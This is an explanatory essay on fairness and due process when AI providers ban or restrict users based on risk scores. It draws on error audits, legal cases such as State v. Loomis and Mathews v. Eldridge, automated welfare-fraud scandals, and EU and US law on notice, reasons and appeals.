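An outside body could in principle find mistakes that a company misses. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* shows how this has worked for social media. The centre, an independent organisation certified under EU law, reviews decisions by platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but it doesn't cover AI chatbots.

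Account suspensions became the appeals body's largest category of dispute soon after it began accepting them in June 2025. By March 2026, users had submitted more than 14,000 suspension disputes, of which more than 5,000 fell within its scope. It could examine the content in fewer than 150 of those. In the great majority of the rest, the platform did not provide the post that had led to the suspension. Some platforms said they couldn't find it, and others sent something of little use, such as the user's profile bio.

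Where the centre did see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 35% of suspension cases. The figure ranged from 25% to 45% across platforms, but each platform had only 20 to 56 cases, so these differences aren't reliable.

We can't apply the 35% to the other suspensions either. The true share of mistakes may be higher, because platforms may find it easier to produce the evidence when a case is clear. Or it may be lower among suspended users in general, because the people who bother with an outside appeal may be those with the best cases. If the centre has reviewed 150 of 5,000 eligible disputes and found 52 suspensions wrong, the reviewed cases alone show only that the share of wrong suspensions among the 5,000 is between about 1%, if all the unreviewed ones were right, and 98%, if all of them were wrong.

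When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default. It did so in about 7,400 of its 10,300 decisions of all kinds. Platforms lost 88% of cases if these defaults are included, and 59% of the cases in which the centre saw the content. The higher figure mostly measures how often platforms failed to send the evidence. A default win may not help the user much, because the centre's decisions aren't binding and platforms don't consistently tell it whether they have complied.

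An AI provider would find it harder to supply the evidence than a social media platform would. The centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, but a score may depend on 40 conversations over three months, none of which broke a rule by itself. The outside reviewer would need all of them, along with the result of each check and the threshold that applied. These conversations are also far more private than most social media posts, so the provider should need the user's permission to share them. Many people who want their account back would surely give it.

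The provider also has to keep the evidence for as long as the user can appeal. The centre accepts disputes up to six months after a suspension. If the provider deletes the conversations before those six months end but keeps the ban, nobody can check whether the ban was right.

### What an error audit would sample

To estimate how many of its bans are wrong, a provider has to review bans that nobody appealed. A small random sample is enough. Suppose a provider has banned 100,000 accounts for suspected misuse, and 4,000 of the users appealed and 600 won. The provider then has careful reviewers look again at 500 accounts whose users appealed, whatever the result, and 500 whose users didn't.

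| | Banned accounts | Wrong bans in the sample of 500 | Estimated wrong bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 4,000 | 150 (30%) | 1,200 |
| Never appealed | 96,000 | 40 (8%) | 7,680 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 8,880 (8.9%) |

The provider's published figures would have shown an overturn rate of 15%, with 0.6% of all bans overturned. The error rate in the audit is 8.9%, or between about 6.6% and 11.2% allowing for chance. The audit also shows that appeals corrected only half of the wrong bans that reached them, and that most wrongly banned users never appealed. These numbers are invented, but a small team at a real provider could do the same exercise in a few weeks.

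The measured error rate depends on the quality of the second review. If the auditors read the same text as the first reviewers and know that the provider banned the user, they will tend to agree with the ban. They should see banned accounts mixed with others, without being told which are which. Two auditors should judge some of the accounts separately, because the error rate is unreliable if verdicts depend on who reads the file. For a smaller group, the provider should also write to the users, ask for evidence and check it. If 8% of bans look wrong from the text alone but 20% look wrong after the users have explained themselves, the text review missed more than half of the mistakes.

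The audit should cover milder measures as well as bans, because appeals won't reveal mistakes about users who don't know that OpenAI has moved them to a stricter refusal boundary. The auditors could draw 500 such accounts at random and check how many should have kept the standard setting.

Misusers that a score missed are harder to find because they are spread thinly among innocent users. Suppose a provider has a million accounts it has never flagged. Misusers own 2% of the 5,000 accounts that scored just below the threshold, but only one in 100,000 of the other 995,000. Auditors who read 1,000 accounts chosen at random from the whole million will probably find no misusers, but they should find about 20 if they read 1,000 from just below the threshold.

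They can't look only there, however, because someone who has learned to avoid flags may have one of the lowest scores on the system, and reading near the threshold won't find them. The provider also needs leads from outside, such as a phishing victim's report or an attacker's files that another company has recovered. When a lead points to an account, the provider can look up the score it had given that account before anyone complained. A few dozen of these cases would show failures of the score that appeals can't reveal, though they would not be a random sample of missed misusers, since they leave out everyone whom nobody caught.

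## Due process and the right to be judged as an individual

Suppose a careful audit shows that 90% of the accounts above a provider's threshold belong to misusers. The hired security tester from the opening example is among the other 10%, and the provider takes away her dual-use help. She has never broken into anything without permission, so she can object that she is being penalized for what other people did. Her objection would be just as strong if the score were right 99% of the time.

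Critics of risk scores in criminal justice raise the same objection. Ravid (2026), in *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law*, argues that the scores turn an autonomous individual into "merely a predicted object". *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (Dancy, 2026) says that a person's score can rise because of parental neglect or domestic violence, which nobody chooses to suffer. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argues that fairer and more accurate tools would not be enough, because punishing people based on a prediction infringes their right to be treated as individuals.

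An AI provider can partly answer Dancy, because an account score depends mostly on what the user chose to type. But the tester's requests were lawful and count against her only because attackers have sent similar ones.

### All judgement generalises

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the best-known reply, which is that nobody can judge a person without generalising. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (Schauer, 2001) starts from a puzzle about evidence. At night, a bus forces a driver off the road. She can't say whose bus it was, but she can prove that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town. In a civil case, she only has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, yet most American courts would reject this evidence on its own. They want "direct" evidence, such as a witness who read the name on the bus.

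Schauer thinks the courts trust witnesses too much. If the driver had read the name in fog, without her glasses and from 300 feet away, a court would almost certainly let her testify, although she might well be less reliable than the 80% figure. He also borrows a problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a town where 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a blue taxi caused an accident. In 100 taxi accidents, the witness would correctly identify 12 blue taxis and mistake 17 green ones for blue, so a taxi the witness calls blue is probably green (17 out of 29, or 59%).

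When we believe a witness, we also generalise, because we rely on how often people in similar conditions have been right before. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a user's conversations has never met him, so she judges him by what people who write like that usually want. Replacing the score with a human reader may make the decision better or worse, but the reader still judges the user by comparing him with others.

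This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks statistics are uniquely unfair, but it doesn't settle which generalisations are fair. In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) argues that the duty to treat people as individuals is a duty to respect their autonomy, which doesn't require giving up generalisation. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen offers a more specific test, which is that people must be able to anticipate which facts will count against them and choose to avoid those facts.

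A score passes Jorgensen's test if it rises because the user asked for ransomware, but not if it rises because a flatmate used the same payment card. The tester's case is harder because she could avoid asking about exploits only by giving up her job, and she can't know how many such requests are too many if the provider keeps its threshold secret.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes that a decision-maker should first consider how much harm a decision would do, then follow a statistical rule only if it uses enough information about the person, and its predictions are certain enough, to justify that harm. By this standard, a provider could delay a reply on weak evidence. Before closing the tester's account, it would have to ask whether its score distinguishes a tester with a contract from one without.

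### Punishing an act and guarding against one

A provider can restrict a user for something she did or for something she might do. The two grounds need different evidence, as Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) argue about criminal trials in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*. In their example, people with a previous burglary conviction commit 80% of the burglaries in an area but make up 1% of its population. A suspect's old conviction therefore seems to multiply the odds of his guilt by about 80.

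Di Bello and colleagues accept this multiplication for the claim that he commits a burglary at some time, but not for the claim that he committed this one. Burglars who pick locks in wealthy streets by day may be very different from burglars in general, so nobody knows what share of them have a record, or what number should replace the 80 when the calculation is about one particular crime.

This step is open to dispute because the shares for the various kinds of burglary must average out to 80%, so someone who knows nothing unusual about this burglary has some reason to use that figure. Di Bello and colleagues reply that we shouldn't average over what we don't know. For example, if we don't know how far away an eyewitness stood, they think we should admit that we can't tell how much weight to give the testimony.

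But the practical point holds even if we accept the factor of 80. In a town of 100,000 people, 1,000 have a record, and there is an 80% chance that the burglar is one of them. Each of them then has a 0.08% chance of being guilty, which is 80 times the average but still far from proof. In the same way, if a bank suffers a phishing attack, a provider may use high risk scores to decide whose account to look at first. If it then finds the text of the phishing email in one user's conversations, that is evidence that this user wrote it.

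Di Bello and colleagues also distinguish precaution from blame. Someone who becomes more alert in an area with many robberies is taking a precaution. A robbery victim who seizes a bystander who fits a stereotype is accusing someone without evidence. The table applies this distinction to AI accounts.

| | Penalty for a past violation | Precaution against a predicted one |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider should be able to show | This user broke a stated rule in particular conversations | The user's risk is high enough to justify the cost to her |
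| What the user can answer | "I didn't write that" or "it wasn't against the rule" | "I do this for a client, and here is the contract" |
| When it should end | After a period that fits the violation | When the risk falls |
| What the notice should say | Which rule she broke | That the provider has not found a violation |

Schauer observes that hardly anyone would accept a seven-year sentence for a man who is 70% likely to have committed a crime that carries ten years. A provider does something similar when it delays replies for users at 5% risk and suspends those at 60%. This is reasonable as a precaution but would be indefensible as a punishment. Insurers and travellers also take more precautions against more likely dangers.

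Account scores often mix the two. A score may combine one request that clearly broke a rule with 30 lawful requests that attackers also tend to make, and the provider then accuses the user of "cyber abuse" in a single notice. A permanent ban is especially hard to justify as a precaution, because the prediction behind it can change within weeks. OpenAI handles its extra checks better, because it tells users that a notice about them doesn't by itself mean it has found a violation.

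#### State v. Loomis

The courts faced a similar mixture in the case of Eric Loomis. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge cited his high COMPAS scores, among other reasons, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't check a formula its maker kept secret, and that using the score meant judging him as a member of a group.

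In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers that went into his score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Any report that contains a score must warn the judge about the score's limits, including that it identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

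The rule draws the line between prediction and punishment in the right place. But a written warning may not be enough to make judges follow it, since they can't forget having read "high risk". A provider can do better by hiding the score from the staff who decide whether a user broke its rules.

### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make the broadest case against such scores. They define "predictive optimization" as systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 possible examples in 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight closely, including COMPAS, Facebook's suicide prediction and a hiring tool.

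Wang and colleagues raise seven objections. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the label may not measure what matters, and the training data may not match the people scored. Social outcomes are hard to predict, errors differ between groups, proper appeals use up the promised savings, and people learn to game the score. They found direct or partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases, and they think technical fixes can't remove these problems. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to justify them before the public has to prove harm.

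The case of a hospital tool supports putting the burden there. In 2017, the healthcare software company Epic released a score for predicting sepsis and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals used it before outside researchers found an AUC of 0.63 in 2021. An AI provider's users would find such a discrepancy harder to discover than hospital researchers did, because users can't see anyone's score or outcome.

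Some account scores fall outside Wang and colleagues' definition, which excludes models that learn from past human verdicts, such as an essay marker trained on teachers' grades. A score trained on reviewers' decisions is more like that essay marker than a forecast. This doesn't help the provider much because, as they point out, such a model has all the faults of human judgement except inconsistency. If the provider then treats the score as the chance of future misuse, it adds a prediction that was never tested in training.

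The best answer to *Against Predictive Optimization* is that the alternatives have faults too. Wang and colleagues themselves present Johnson and Zhang's argument that fixed bureaucratic rules are crude and that agencies rarely test them. Human judgement is costly and inconsistent. An AI provider that gave up account scores could judge every request separately, but it would miss attackers who split their work across several requests. It could refuse a whole subject to everyone, as Anthropic nearly did with biology when it launched Fable 5, but that stops far more honest work. Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries for scarce goods such as university places, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance. A lottery for hacking tools would admit attackers and security testers at the same rate.

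Wang and colleagues allow for this answer. They accept that a system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm. They also hold private firms to a lower standard than governments, and apply a higher standard where people have little choice or the consequences are severe. A user restricted by one provider can usually switch to a competitor, but not if only one or two models can do the work she needs. In the journal version, Wang and colleagues (2024) no longer describe their thesis as presumptive illegitimacy and instead say that the concerns cause this kind of system "to fail on its own terms".

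The seven objections give good reason to put the burden of proof on the provider, particularly for bans, because it alone holds the data. A provider that can't say how often its score is wrong about security researchers hasn't met that burden. The objections don't show, however, that providers should abandon account scores.

### What a fair procedure costs and prevents

American courts use a test that Justice Powell set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, and wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended. It gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He disputed its account in writing, and the agency ended his payments. Eldridge sued, arguing that he should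 have had a hearing first.

The Supreme Court weighed three things: what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake and how much a further safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. It ruled against Eldridge. Wrongly stopped payments could take more than a year to restore, but the claimant would then get all the money missed. The decision to stop payments also rested mainly on medical reports, which a hearing would do little to improve. Before his payments stopped, Eldridge had been given the reasons and a chance to see his file and reply.

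Most banned AI users get much less process than Eldridge did, and their cases are less suited to a decision on paper. Judging whether a user means harm requires deciding whether to believe her, and Powell noted that written submissions work badly when credibility matters. A wrongly banned user also can't get back the weeks of work she lost.

The test can also be used to estimate the value of notifying users before banning them. Suppose a provider plans 100 bans, 20 of them wrong, and would avoid 10 of the wrong ones by hearing from the users first. If each wrong ban does $20,000 of harm and reading each reply costs $50 in staff time, the provider spends $5,000 to read all 100 replies and prevents $200,000 of harm. An attacker could exploit the delay, but the provider can withhold dual-use help while it waits for a reply.

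*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron, shows that this arithmetic fails for computer systems because working out a system's logic has a high fixed cost, while the benefit builds up over many decisions. Suppose it costs $500,000 to find out why a detector mistakes job applications for hacking. No one would spend that for a single recruiter who stands to lose $20,000, but if 1,000 people each stand to lose that much from the same fault, finding it saves $20 million.

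Citron identifies other weaknesses in the old procedures. Some systems keep no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so nobody can review it. Hearing officers tend to assume the computer is right. Programmers also change rules when they turn them into code, making policy that the public never gets to debate. Citron therefore wants investigators to check the quality of the whole system, instead of relying only on individuals to contest their own cases.

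Mashaw's *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* criticises the *Mathews* test for focusing on technique and neglecting the values due process serves. One such value is that people should understand what an institution has done to them and why. The tester may deserve an explanation even if it wouldn't change the outcome.

### When the state automated its accusations

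Without these safeguards, Michigan and Australia used systems that relied on averages to accuse people of having received money they weren't entitled to. Neither system predicted future behavior.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS from 2013 to 2015 to look for fraud. When an employer reported a worker's wages for a quarter, MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks, so that someone who had lost a job halfway through the quarter seemed to have hidden income. The agency posted questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as a sign of fraud. It accused about 40,000 people of fraud, demanded penalties of up to four times the benefits, and seized wages and tax refunds.

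The state later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. Even when staff had taken some part, about 44% of the findings were wrong. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the victims could seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported every two weeks with their annual tax records. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose her job, and truthfully report no income while on benefits in the second half. The scheme would divide her earnings by 26 and treat her as having earned A$1,000 every two weeks all year. The government told recipients in this position to repay benefits unless they could prove they hadn't earned the income, sometimes with payslips that were years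 old.

Between 2015 and 2019 the government claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people in this way. In November 2019 it conceded in court that such a debt was unlawful. It then refunded about A$750 million and cancelled the remaining debts. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

Appeals didn't stop either scheme quickly, because each person could contest only their own debt, while the fault was in a formula that applied to everyone. Citron warned about this situation. An AI provider could likewise answer thousands of appeals without finding a systematic fault in its detector.

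#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff who checked high-scoring applications got no explanation of the score. Parents who had made small mistakes, such as a missing signature, often had to repay everything they had received, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

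Wang and colleagues put the number of parents wrongly accused of fraud at 30,000 and blame the lack of any real way to contest the decisions. The Dutch prime minister and his cabinet resigned in January 2021. The country's data protection authority later fined the tax authority twice, once over its use of nationality and once over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The tax authority had put people on that list without telling them, sometimes on weak grounds, and kept their names there too long.

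The response to the score harmed the parents at least as much as the score itself. The same model would have done far less damage if a high score had led to a phone call about the missing signature.

#### Latif v. Holder

The US case *Latif v. Holder* (2014) tested how much a government must tell people when it restricts them based on a secret prediction. Thirteen US citizens and permanent residents, some military veterans, couldn't board flights. When they used the government's complaints procedure, they received letters that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the no-fly list and gave no reasons.

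A federal judge in Oregon applied the *Mathews* test and ruled the procedure unconstitutional. The judge found that the plaintiffs had lost an important freedom, and that the risk of error was high because they couldn't correct false information. The government's interest in security was very strong, but it didn't justify telling them nothing. The government then told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list, and changed the procedure so that Americans who complain can learn whether they are on the list and may get an unclassified summary of the reasons. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that the new procedure gave the remaining plaintiffs enough process, though they still couldn't see the classified evidence.

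The US government can tell suspected terrorists that they are on a list, so an AI provider should be able to tell a virologist that it has set her account to refuse more requests.

### What binds a private provider

None of these rulings binds OpenAI or Anthropic. The due process clauses of the US Constitution restrain governments, so a user generally can't sue a company for closing her account without a hearing. If the company reports her to the police, the police must respect her constitutional rights, but those rights don't restrict the company's own decision.

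Users must therefore rely mainly on contracts and consumer law. Providers write the contracts and usually reserve the right to suspend anyone they believe has broken their rules. In the European Union, courts can strike out standard terms that unfairly favour a business over a consumer, such as one that lets the business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice or a serious reason. A freelance tester who uses her account for work may not count as a consumer.

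In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It did so in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly matched thousands of customers to suspected shoplifters. Staff had followed, searched or accused some of these customers. The settlement barred Rite Aid for five years from using the technology for security. The same law could apply to a provider that promises human review of appeals and then lets software decide them all.

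#### What borrowers can demand

Federal law gives Americans much stronger rights when a lender refuses them because of a credit report, though some states give AI users extra rights to see the data a company holds.

| | Refused a loan because of a credit report | Restricted because of an AI provider's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The lender must tell the applicant and name the credit agency | No general duty |
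| Reasons | The lender must give its main reasons | No general duty |
| Access | A free copy of the report on request within 60 days | Up to the provider |
| Correction | The agency must usually investigate a dispute within 30 days and delete what it can't verify | An appeal, if the provider offers one |
| Time limit | Usually seven years for bad debts, ten for bankruptcies | None |

The credit reporting law covers information that an agency supplies to others for decisions on matters such as credit, insurance and jobs. It normally doesn't cover a company's record of its own dealings with a customer. AI providers might come closer to being covered if they bought risk scores from an outside firm or shared lists of suspected misusers.

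Even these rights have a gap. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because TransUnion had warned in his credit report that he might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people with false alerts in their files could sue over them. TransUnion had sent those 1,853 people's reports to businesses. The majority held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm because nobody else had seen their alerts. On this reasoning, an AI user might struggle to sue in federal court over a false flag that sits unused in her record. She could more easily show concrete harm if the flag led the provider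 to restrict her account.

#### Automated decisions under European privacy law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or the law allows it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

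A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a provider to argue that it avoids Article 22 by having someone approve each ban. In that case, a lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

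That year, an Amsterdam appeals court ruled on a case closer to that of AI users who lose their accounts. It found that Uber had closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud with little more than symbolic human involvement. The drivers lost their livelihood, so the effect was clearly significant. A freelance tester who lost access to her main tool could make a similar argument, but someone who used a chatbot for recipes probably couldn't.

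The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she could demand an intelligible explanation of how the agency had used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides what the person may see.

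For a flagged tester, such an explanation might read: "We restricted your account mainly because of repeated requests for working exploits. Proof of a client's permission would have changed the decision." She could act on that without learning any threshold.

These rights may shrink, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The European Parliament and the member states would have to adopt the change before it took effect. Britain has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which generally allows significant automated decisions as long as people can get an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

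#### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to a due process code for online accounts. Under Article 17, a company that hosts users' content must give reasons when it suspends an account because that content is illegal or breaks its terms. The company must state the facts it relied on, the rule, how long the restriction lasts, whether it used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and bars them from deciding those complaints by software alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe.

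Chatbots don't fit these categories well. Articles 20 and 21 apply to platforms that spread users' content to the public, and most chats are private. But a chat published through a public link may count, as may a program that a user builds with the AI and shares. Article 17 covers hosting more broadly, but lawyers can argue about whether a chatbot hosts a conversation or simply answers the user. In its February 2026 report under the act, Anthropic says that the act covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, which the overview doesn't name. A user might therefore have a right to reasons and an outside appeal over a published chat but not over a private one.

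Article 17 may not cover restrictions based on prediction. It applies when a company acts because the user's content is illegal or breaks its terms. A provider that restricts the tester because people like her are risky, without finding that she broke a rule, could argue that the article doesn't apply. It might then have to explain less than a provider that had evidence of a violation.

Social media companies also show that a formal duty to give reasons can produce little explanation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that eight large platforms filed 630 million statements of reasons in a public EU database in the second half of 2025. Earlier studies it reviews found that platforms often used broad categories and cited their terms of service without saying which provision the user had broken.

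### Secrecy and reasons

Providers have a serious argument against giving full reasons for a ban. An attacker with 20 accounts could send a slightly different request from each, and if the provider told him which message triggered each ban, he would soon learn which wording gets through. An honest tester has only one account and no wish to run such experiments, so detailed reasons could help the attacker more than the tester.

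A general reason helps an innocent user more than it helps an abuser. Someone who tried to build a phishing kit already knows why he lost his account, so he learns little from a notice that lists "phishing" as the reason. A general reason would have helped the security recruiter who pasted CVs into ChatGPT and had to guess what had gone wrong.

#### The category and the period

A provider could tell each restricted user which kind of misuse it suspects and when the activity took place. OpenAI gave the recruiter only the category "cyber abuse", which covers both stealing passwords and taking apart a television. If the notice had read "Suspected exploit development, 3 to 5 October", the recruiter would have known to look at the CVs from that week. Dates would also help an attacker work out which message was flagged, particularly if he had sent only one suspicious message in that time. To reduce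 that risk, the provider could give a week or a month instead of a day, and use longer periods for suspected biological weapons work than for spam.

This works less well for a score built up over many months. A notice that read "Several categories, January to September" would leave a busy professional with hundreds of conversations to search. Banned users also need to be able to read their conversations, so the provider should let them download their history unless it contains something dangerous. If a restriction is based on prediction, the provider should state in the notice what evidence would lift it.

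#### Confidential review

Someone outside the provider could see the full evidence and keep it secret. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment gives regulators and courts this role for trade secrets, and an independent reviewer could do the same for AI bans. The reviewer could check the threshold, read the flagged conversations and find out whether the provider had applied its own rules, while an attacker would learn only the result.

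A confidential reviewer can't correct a mistake that only the user could explain. Britain had this problem with suspected terrorists it had placed under strict controls without trial. Security-cleared lawyers could see the secret evidence but could not discuss it with the suspects. In 2009 the country's highest court ruled that the suspects themselves must know enough about the allegations to answer them. Confidential review of a ban has the same weakness unless the reviewer can question the user. Asking "Did a client hire you in October, and can we call them?" reveals very little about the detector and may settle the case.

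#### Time limits on flags

A provider can put a time limit on flags without revealing how its detector works, and the limit stops old mistakes from piling up. Suppose a provider flags a random 1 in 1,000 innocent accounts each month. If flags never expire, about 5.8% of them will have at least one flag after five years. If flags expire after six months, about 0.6% will have one at any given time.

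American credit law already works this way, and lenders manage without knowing about most debts from ten years ago. The right period for AI accounts is probably much shorter. Since a patient attacker can wait for his flags to lapse, the limit should depend on what the provider has confirmed. The provider could keep a confirmed attempt to build a weapon on record for years, and delete an unconfirmed flag after six months unless a reviewer has found a specific reason to keep it.
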